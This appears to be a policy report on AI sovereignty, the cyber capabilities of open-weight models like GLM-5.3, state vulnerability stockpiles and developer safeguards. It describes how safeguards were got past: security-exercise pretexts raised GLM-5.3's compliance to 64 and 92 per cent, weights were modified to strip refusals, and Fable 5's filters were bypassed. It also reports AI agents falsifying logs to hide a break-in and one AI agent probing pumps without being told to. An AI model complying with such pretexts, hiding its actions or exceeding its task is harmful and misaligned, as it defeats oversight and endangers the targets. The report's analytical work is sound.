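AI sovereignty is the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technologies. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring it with two fractions, the share of a country's AI computing power that is its own and the share of the frontier models available to it that it developed itself. A country that owns 40 per cent of its computing power and developed one of its five available models would score 0.4 and 0.2. The fractions measure dependence but not strength, since a country with one small computer and no foreign services would score 1 for computing. They also miss dependence deeper in the supply chain, such as a national data centre that uses American chips.

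Most of the costs below are rough estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Option | Indicative cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Political concessions | The producer state breaks or reinterprets its promise |
| Hosting models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The models fall behind and no newer ones are available |
| Pooled computing centres | $3–5 billion for 100,000 processors | Partners disagree over priorities; chips are imported |
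| Adapting an open-weight model for national use | Less than $10 million per model | Developers stop publishing strong models |

Guaranteed access is the only option that offers the strongest models. A useful agreement would require published grounds for restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions for allies' security agencies and infrastructure operators. It may also come with conditions, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted as part of its AI partnership with the United States. The guarantee is hard to trust, because a government that reserves the right to change its list of approved users at any time can also change a list of approved countries.

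Hosting a model locally prevents a remote shutoff if the country holds the model's parameters itself, but not if a foreign company merely places its servers there. Anthropic is considering Australia as a site for data centres, but a US order to the company would apply to those too. The United States could also let an ally host a closed model, though this would mean sending its parameters abroad, which Rozenshtein considers the case that export law most clearly covers. That leaves most countries with open-weight models, which still need substantial hardware. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors.

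Pooling lets small states share that expense. The European Union plans four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, while the American developer SpaceXAI has about 550,000 at a single site. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and Europe imports the processors. The partners would have to agree in advance whose hospitals and power companies come first when several countries need the machines on the same day.

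National models range from cheap adaptations to attempts to build frontier models. India supports models trained on Indian languages, which meet needs that foreign developers neglect but don't replace Mythos. A single frontier training run may cost over a billion dollars by 2027, but matching an older model is much easier. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so matching last year's model takes about a third of the computing power it originally took. Such a model may be enough for routine defence, but not for finding flaws that an attacker can find with a newer one.

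Britain has tried most of these options. It is expanding public computing power, has its own institute for testing models, and is backing an open-weight national model due in late 2026. Its largest public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Fable in June, along with all other users.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback. For most dependent states, the second producer state would be China. An electricity company may reasonably refuse to send its code to a Chinese provider, and China could also restrict access to its models. The open-weight fallback is less controversial, but it has to work under pressure, so security teams would need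 to practise switching to it and find out beforehand which tasks the weaker model cannot do.

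## Open-weight models and the spread of cyber capability

An open-weight model running on a ministry's own machines keeps working regardless of what the states that produce AI models decide, and so does a criminal's copy. This mattered less when models anyone could download were poor at exploiting software flaws. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that comes close to Claude Mythos Preview in some tests of writing exploits.

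### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious use, ban customers, repair a safeguard that fails, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. All but the training depend on controlling the servers. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public. Even the trained refusals are often easy to remove, because users can change the weights.

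Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The model refused a plainly malicious request. When the researchers described the same work as an authorised security exercise, it complied 64 per cent of the time, and another simple technique raised that to 92 per cent. A copy they had modified to weaken its refusals complied every time. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the modified copy kept broadly the same scientific ability, and that several other developers published modified versions within days of the model's release.

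These techniques failed against Claude in Anthropic's tests, although GTG-1002 and CyberCartel had both used similar pretexts to get Claude to help with real attacks. Anthropic can respond to misuse of Claude by banning the account or adding a filter, but Z.ai can't do either when a copy of GLM-5.3 is running on someone else's computer.

### From a download to an attack

An attacker who has downloaded a model still needs hardware to run it, software to connect it to tools, and the skill to choose targets and check results. Running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. An intelligence service can afford that. A gang can rent processors or pay a hosting company to run the model, but that company might notice what the gang is doing.

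GLM-5.3-Flash, the light version of the model, needs less hardware than the full version. An Anthropic researcher gave it public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In another session, the full model found new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and built a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. This took about a day and less than an hour of human attention.

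The people in these experiments were security researchers who knew which flaws were promising and what a working exploit should do. A beginner might not have got as far. An organised group may need very little time to adopt a new model. CyberCartel's system could already switch from Claude to Kimi, and replacing the model in such a system is much easier than building the system.

### Kimi K3 in July

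In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. They compared it with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | – |
| Browser-engine flaws exploited to run chosen code, of 41 | – | 0 | About 20 on average |
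| Average step reached in the simulated company network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 could score 32 per cent without completing a single exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for the steps on the way.

The closed models ran with their system-level safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models was therefore smaller than the gap in scores. The institutes could also run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

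### GLM-5.3 a month later

Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show how much the gap depends on the task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

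In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 performed close to the older Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and Kimi K3 in none. The small differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Anthropic has some reason to stress the danger, because it competes with Z.ai and favours government safety testing of such models, but it says its findings broadly match CAISI's.

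GLM-5.3 is weaker at long attacks. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) had found the same weakness in the earlier model, which handled single techniques about as well as its American rivals but could not keep going through a long chain of dependent steps.

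In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as a success, so scores on published flaws may overstate what the model can do with unfamiliar software. However, memory cannot explain the new browser flaws it found for Anthropic.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since the best closed models first had the ability that an open-weight model has now. Of the estimates below, those from CAISI (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measure general ability, and the rest measure cyber skills. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises one of the cyber studies, by the firm Lyptus Research.

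| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Several | Length of cyber task a model can complete | 5.7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable ones since January | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
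| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests combined | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests combined | 6 to 7 |

A model's lag can vary with the measure used. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability. AISI's two figures differ because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled.

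The two estimates for GLM-5.3 come from different sets of tests, and the uneven progress of closed models may have widened the difference. Closed models improved suddenly in April 2026, so a small difference in score can add two months to the lag. An August model that scores level with Mythos Preview is four months behind, but one that scores slightly lower matches the models of February and is six months behind.

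Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed models, the gap in ability widens if closed models start improving faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model *L* months behind can complete tasks 2^(−L/d) times as long. Lyptus estimates *d* at 5.7 months. At that rate, an open-weight model four months behind can complete tasks about 61 per cent as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 43 per cent as long.

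Spending more can make up part of the difference. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks more than three times as long with five times the token budget. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI puts a full attempt at its simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the cheaper models.

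AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch in November.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is usually cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

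The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling other developers' models. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that the resulting models only appear to match the originals, on selected benchmarks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, did not respond to a request for comment from Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

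Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. This neither confirms nor rules out distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, because that can happen during post-training.

Test results don't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results with exploits, but a shortage of computing power could have the same effect. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. GLM-5.3's skill at exploits is harder to explain by distillation alone, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and put strong safeguards on Fable 5.

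Whether GLM-5.3 learned from Claude makes no difference to what a criminal can do with it, but it matters more for predicting the next model. American companies could lengthen Chinese developers' lag by detecting and blocking customers who collect answers in bulk, but this would achieve little unless those developers depend heavily on distillation.

### Whether to restrict open weights

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. This is a good reason for caution when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. The danger is also less speculative than it was. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

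Waiting also hurts defenders, who need capable models. An organisation outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes can use GLM-5.3 to search its own code. If it runs the model itself, it doesn't have to show that code to a foreign company, and no government can cut off its access the way the United States did with Fable 5 in June. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to traeai. Organisations with the staff to fix the flaws they find benefit most.

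The case for restricting open-weight models is weakest on enforcement. The strongest open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not affect them. The US government could forbid American companies to use or host them, but criminals would ignore a rule that law-abiding defenders followed.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. This was premature, because a month later Kimi K3, which was better than any open-weight model available when Uren wrote, failed to complete a single browser exploit. GLM-5.3 has since made the argument much stronger for Mythos Preview, but not for the newer closed models, which are still well ahead at exploits and long attacks. Restricting those models can still give defenders some extra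 months.

On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, only selected partners and verified users would have access to the most sensitive cyber functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

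Two weeks is short compared with the 71 days PHP's developers needed for one repair. The stronger safeguards did not achieve much either, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular later gave it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and that its leading laboratories would probably take corrective measures. Even if refusals improved, users could remove them by changing the weights, so a delay helps mainly by letting trusted partners search their own software for flaws first. A longer delay would give them time to repair it.

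## Secret flaws, escalation and rules between states

Extra time helps defenders only with flaws that somebody tells them about, and governments keep some flaws secret. An intelligence service with a secret flaw in a mail server may be able to read a foreign ministry's correspondence for years. The service loses that access if it reports the flaw, because the ministry gets the patch along with everyone else. But keeping the flaw secret leaves hospitals and banks in the service's own country exposed to anyone else who finds it.

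### How Washington and Beijing handle secret flaws

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An agency that learns of an unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies. If their experts can't agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the Treasury and the departments of Commerce and Energy as well as the intelligence agencies.

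The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether a patch would reach most users. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying or military operations, taking into account whether another method would do the same job. It also considers the effect on relations with companies and allies. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, so the result depends heavily on the board members' judgement. Every year, the board reviews each flaw it has kept secret. The charter also exempts some flaws from the normal procedure, including those that an agency obtained under a partner agreement that restricts disclosure.

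The White House published the charter after the group Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA attack tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Other attackers then used the tools, most famously in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so the attack hit machines whose owners had not installed it. An intelligence service that keeps a flaw secret therefore has to consider that others may steal it as well as discover it independently.

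China requires vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* explains. Three agencies issued the rules jointly in July 2021, and they took effect that September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). People who find flaws may not share unpublished ones with anyone overseas except the product's manufacturer. Article 6 only "encourages" individuals to report flaws, according to the translation in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) therefore overstates the rules when it says that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. But if a researcher reports a flaw to a vendor, it still reaches the state within two days because the vendor must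 pass it on.

American researchers and officials believe that China's hackers then use these reports. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by a commission that advises Congress, concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) made the most detailed case, and The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* summarises its finding that the state shares the reports with its hackers. In leaked chat records attributed to the Chinese contractor i-Soon, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. "Likely" is fair, since a request does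 not prove that the ministry handed anything over.

AI makes the two-day rule more useful to an attacker. If a vendor takes 30 days to repair a flaw, the state knows about it for 28 days before the patch comes out. Writing an exploit used to take weeks of skilled work, which used up most of that time. A model that writes one in hours leaves the state nearly all 28 days for spying.

The United States has no equivalent duty to report. Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, is voluntary, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Any central collection of unpatched flaws attracts thieves, even if its owner only wants to fix them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Gold Eagle will become a high-value target.

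### What a shorter wait does to a stockpile

If the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw is *p* each year, the average wait until that happens is 1/*p* years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by the research institute RAND, estimated *p* at 5.7 per cent, which implies a wait of about 17.5 years. The other rates in the table are assumptions.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds a flaw | Average wait | Of 100 flaws, still secret after one year | After five years |
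|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 17.5 years | 94 | 75 |
| 20% | 5 years | 80 | 33 |
| 50% | 2 years | 50 | 3 |

The 17.5-year figure comes from extrapolating a one-year rate far into the future. RAND's own figure for the life of a secret zero-day was 6.9 years, based on a small private collection. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a guide to the economics of the exploit trade, describes even that as almost certainly too long for 2026.

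Nobody has measured how much AI has raised the rate. Jeffrey Martin of the security company Xint wrote for Federal News Network that his team had reproduced Anthropic's findings in FreeBSD and FFmpeg and found 12 more zero-days in the same code. The PHP case, in which several teams found the same weakness within six weeks, is better evidence, because reproducing a published finding is easier than making it independently. Martin's team also found the Linux flaw Copy Fail in an hour, so any intelligence service that had been keeping that flaw secret would have lost the use of it.

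The number of remaining flaws matters as well. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and a rival finds 50 of them a year at random, the rival has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw that year. If AI lets the rival find 500 a year, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Real searches are not random, and two services that use similar models will probably look in similar places, which makes them even more likely to find the same flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with the open-weight model Kimi K3, so people outside any access programme could also find them.

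A higher *p* can favour disclosure. Suppose a flaw gives a service intelligence worth 10 units a year, but would do the country 100 units of harm if a hostile state found it. If *p* is 5.7 per cent, the expected harm from keeping the flaw for a year is 5.7 units, less than the intelligence is worth, so keeping it is worthwhile. If *p* is 50 per cent, the expected harm is 50 units, and the service should report the flaw.

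That calculation assumes every other finder is hostile. If nine finders in ten would report the flaw to its maker, the expected loss at 50 per cent drops to 5 units, and keeping the flaw is again the better choice. But a patch will probably fix the flaw within a couple of years, so the service has a reason to use it soon. The choice between disclosure and early use therefore depends on who else is searching, how much the country relies on the software, and whether the service has a target worth attacking now. Early use is also risky, because the victim may capture the exploit and use it against others.

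The American review procedure was designed for a slow rate of rediscovery, meaning that other people would seldom find the flaws the government keeps secret. If the rate were 50 per cent a year, others would find half of those flaws before the board's next annual review. To hold the risk between reviews at the 2017 level of about 5.7 per cent, the board would have to review each flaw every month. It would also have far more flaws to review if government agencies searched the way Anthropic has, finding tens of thousands of candidates in under a year.

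AI may also make disclosure easier, because an intelligence service that can quickly find another flaw gives up less by reporting one. But competition between states discourages disclosure. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council study that urged the United States to strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive with China.

### Reading an intruder's purpose

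Pre-positioning means gaining quiet access to a system and keeping it for use in a later conflict. Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. Escalation means a conflict becomes more severe or wider in scope, though neither side may have wanted that. Pre-positioning makes escalation more likely because the victim has to guess what the intruder intends.

The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies have linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the agencies warned that it had entered the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used tools already on the machines, which made it hard to notice. The agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, largely because the choice of targets made little sense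 for ordinary spying. China denied involvement.

AI makes it harder to infer an attacker's intentions from its choice of target. When each intrusion took months of skilled work, attackers needed a reason to spend that time on a small waterworks, so the target was evidence of their priorities. An AI agent that can attack hundreds of organisations with little effort may enter a waterworks only because it was easy. It may also look for the pumps without being told to, as Claude did in Monterrey. An investigator could therefore mistake a criminal using such an agent for a state preparing for war.

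An intrusion may also have no hostile purpose. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and falsified logs to hide their activity. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, its investigators would have found American models, a sustained attack and an attempt to cover it up. They could reasonably have suspected the US government.

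Some evidence survives. A closed model's developer can trace an attack to a user account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, although a rival government may not believe what an American company says about an American model. An open-weight model may leave no such record. A long campaign is still more revealing than a single break-in, because an intruder who spends five years in one port's network, stealing nothing and renewing access whenever it lapses, is unlikely to be there by accident.

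States have usually answered cyber operations with restraint. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and the United States responded to Volt Typhoon mainly by removing the intruders and publishing warnings. But in those cases officials had months to work out what had happened. If AI agents disrupted several services in an afternoon during a crisis over Taiwan, officials would have much less information when deciding how to respond.

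### The nuclear argument

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still strike back after an attack. Some people fear that AI will find flaws that let one state disable another's nuclear forces. To do this, the attacker would have to find suitable flaws, reach the systems that contain them, and stop nearly all retaliation.

The flaws plausibly exist, since nuclear forces run on complex software, some of it old. Finding them would be hard, because AI is best at finding flaws in software it can read or run, and no state publishes the code of its launch systems. A spy could steal the code, or the attacker could instead look for flaws in the commercial software of supporting systems, such as communications networks.

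Reaching the core systems is harder still, because states keep them off the internet and often build them from unusual equipment. An attacker might need an agent inside or a tampered component from a supplier, and AI helps little with either. AI could help more with attacks on the power and telephone networks around a base, but armed forces plan for losing those in a war.

The weakest premise is that an attacker could stop retaliation, and few leaders would risk their country on it. An attacker who had to disable ten independent systems, with a 90 per cent chance of disabling each, would have only a 35 per cent chance of disabling them all. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real systems without risking discovery, and even a small repair could break an exploit without the attacker knowing.

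Leaders may still act on fear. A government that finds an intruder in its early-warning network can't be sure what else the intruder has reached. It might put its forces on higher alert or give more commanders launch authority, even if the intruder only wanted to spy on conventional forces that share the network. Both steps make an accident more likely. AI-found flaws therefore endanger deterrence much more through misread intrusions than through a successful disarming attack.

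In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The agreement rules out a machine launching on its own, but a person given false data by a compromised sensor can still make a terrible decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also concedes, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

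### Cheaper zero-days and the spyware trade

Spyware companies sell governments the means to break into phones, and they need a steady supply of zero-days to do it. According to the Atlantic Council commentary, these companies exploited more zero-days in 2025 than any other group on Google's list, including states such as China. The cost of finding flaws in products such as Apple's iOS has kept most would-be competitors out of this market.

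A company can spread the cost of one exploit over many customers. If a hypothetical exploit costs $2 million and 20 governments use it, each has to cover $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200,000, a newcomer with two customers can charge the same price. Cheaper exploits therefore favour small sellers. Customers also lose less when a victim discovers a cheaper exploit, so they may use it on less important targets, such as local journalists.

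Sanctions would then be less effective, because they work partly by cutting a company's income until it can't recover its development costs, and lower costs are easier to recover. New sellers could also appear faster than governments can sanction them. The iOS exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword have already reached organised criminals outside the traditional trade.

Phone makers can use AI too. Their most effective response is to remove a whole class of flaw, for instance by rewriting code in a language such as Rust that prevents most memory errors. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that AI is making such rewriting much cheaper. If so, ordinary flaws will become cheap while exploits for the best-protected phones may stay expensive, and owners of older phones will face most of the added risk.

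### Norms and talks

UN members already have rules on cyber attacks, though none are binding. A group of government experts agreed on 11 norms in 2015, and all UN members endorsed them in 2021. One norm is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use. Others are that states should not knowingly let attackers operate from their territory and should encourage responsible reporting of flaws.

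These norms apply whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they leave gaps that AI makes more important. Volt Typhoon's quiet access damaged nothing, so China could argue that it broke no norm even if the American account is correct. An agent that shuts down a hospital by accident would fall outside a norm against intentional damage. The norm on reporting flaws is loose enough that both Washington and Beijing can claim to follow it.

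The United States and China also agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, reported that Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyber attacks at the September summit. The summit produced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

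It is unclear what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the two countries had not settled what type of incident would call for a warning or what a warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November there was no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital.

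Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't use a hotline to pass on a warning that a company hasn't yet given it. The Medicare breach shows that companies can delay, since OpenAI did not tell Australia as soon as it found out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two leaders and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war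 must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be about as much as relations between the two countries allow. A channel could still prevent a mistake like the hypothetical one at the Chinese power company, if American officials called before investigators drew their own conclusions. But a state could also use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would want technical evidence as well as an apology.

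### Whether anyone could check a new limit

States could go further by banning pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure, putting nuclear command systems off limits to hacking, or promising to disclose flaws within a fixed time. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for treating disclosure as a coordinated international effort. Others would need a way to tell whether a state had kept any such promise.

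Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot reliably count a stockpile of secret software flaws, which fits on a memory stick and can be copied before they arrive. A full inspection would also destroy the stockpile's value, because the state would have to reveal its flaws to a rival. Monitoring AI-run searches for flaws would not help much, since a search for flaws to repair looks the same as a search for flaws to exploit.

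| Limit | What another state could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No damage to critical infrastructure | Whether a service failed and usually how | Who ordered the attack |
| No pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure | Intruders it finds in its own networks | Intruders it has missed, and what they want |
| No intrusion into nuclear command systems | The same, on networks it watches closely | Spying on shared networks, and its purpose |
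| Disclosure of flaws within a fixed time | Flaws the other state reports | Flaws it keeps |
| Human control of military decisions | Published doctrine | Whether the human does more than approve |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Incidents that reach its own systems | Whether an "accident" was deliberate |

When a state discloses a flaw, a dated digital fingerprint like those Anthropic published for its browser exploits could show that the state already held the flaw by that date, but not whether it holds others.

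Limits on conduct are therefore more realistic than limits on possession. Violating a ban on damaging hospitals or water supplies at least leaves evidence, which the victim can investigate without entering another state's territory. Each nuclear power also has its own reason to comply with the ban on touching nuclear command systems, because it would suffer if a rival panicked. Neither rule would stop a state that expects to escape blame.

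Some experts put more weight on deterrence. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority. A state can threaten retaliation without inspectors or a signed agreement, but it must be able to reliably identify the attacker. Retaliating against the wrong state could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

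## Safeguards on the models: testing before release and control of access

A developer can limit the use of a closed model without a treaty or inspectors, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities before release and use staged access, giving the model first to chosen defenders and to others later or with restrictions. It can also verify who its customers are, filter out dangerous requests and answers, and monitor accounts for misuse.

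| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The release of a model whose dangers nobody has noticed | Dangers the testers miss, and harm the model does during the tests |
| Staged access | Attackers' use of the model in its early months | Rival models, stolen accounts and partners who misuse the model |
| Verification of users | Anonymous customers and people with false identities | A real professional with bad intentions, or a thief using that person's account |
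| Filters and monitoring | Requests that look harmful, and repeated misuse by one account | Harmful work that looks legitimate, especially in small steps |

A filter that checks only the text of a request to search the code of Harbour, the fictional file server, can't distinguish Harbour's maker from a foreign intelligence service. Developers can distinguish them by verifying customers, but verification doesn't show what an employee of Harbour's maker will do with the answer. Developers therefore use both measures, and they can relax the filters for customers they have verified.

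### Project Glasswing and the filtered model

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and launched Project Glasswing to let organisations that maintain widely used software find and repair flaws in it first. Anthropic reasoned that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers, some less careful, would soon have similar models. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose repairs protect everyone who installs them. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

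On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 partners to about 200. Many of the new partners were in power, water, health care and communications. The company expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, so the programme covered fewer than one in 500 of them. Opening the model to that many people required filters that could stop attackers while letting defenders work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not built such filters and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

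A week later it released Fable 5 to the public anyway, with filters that gave up much of the precision by blocking cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* describes the restricted Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with key safeguards removed, so the public version's safety depended on its filters. Amazon's researchers got past the filters within days, which led to the export-control directive and the shutdown of both models.

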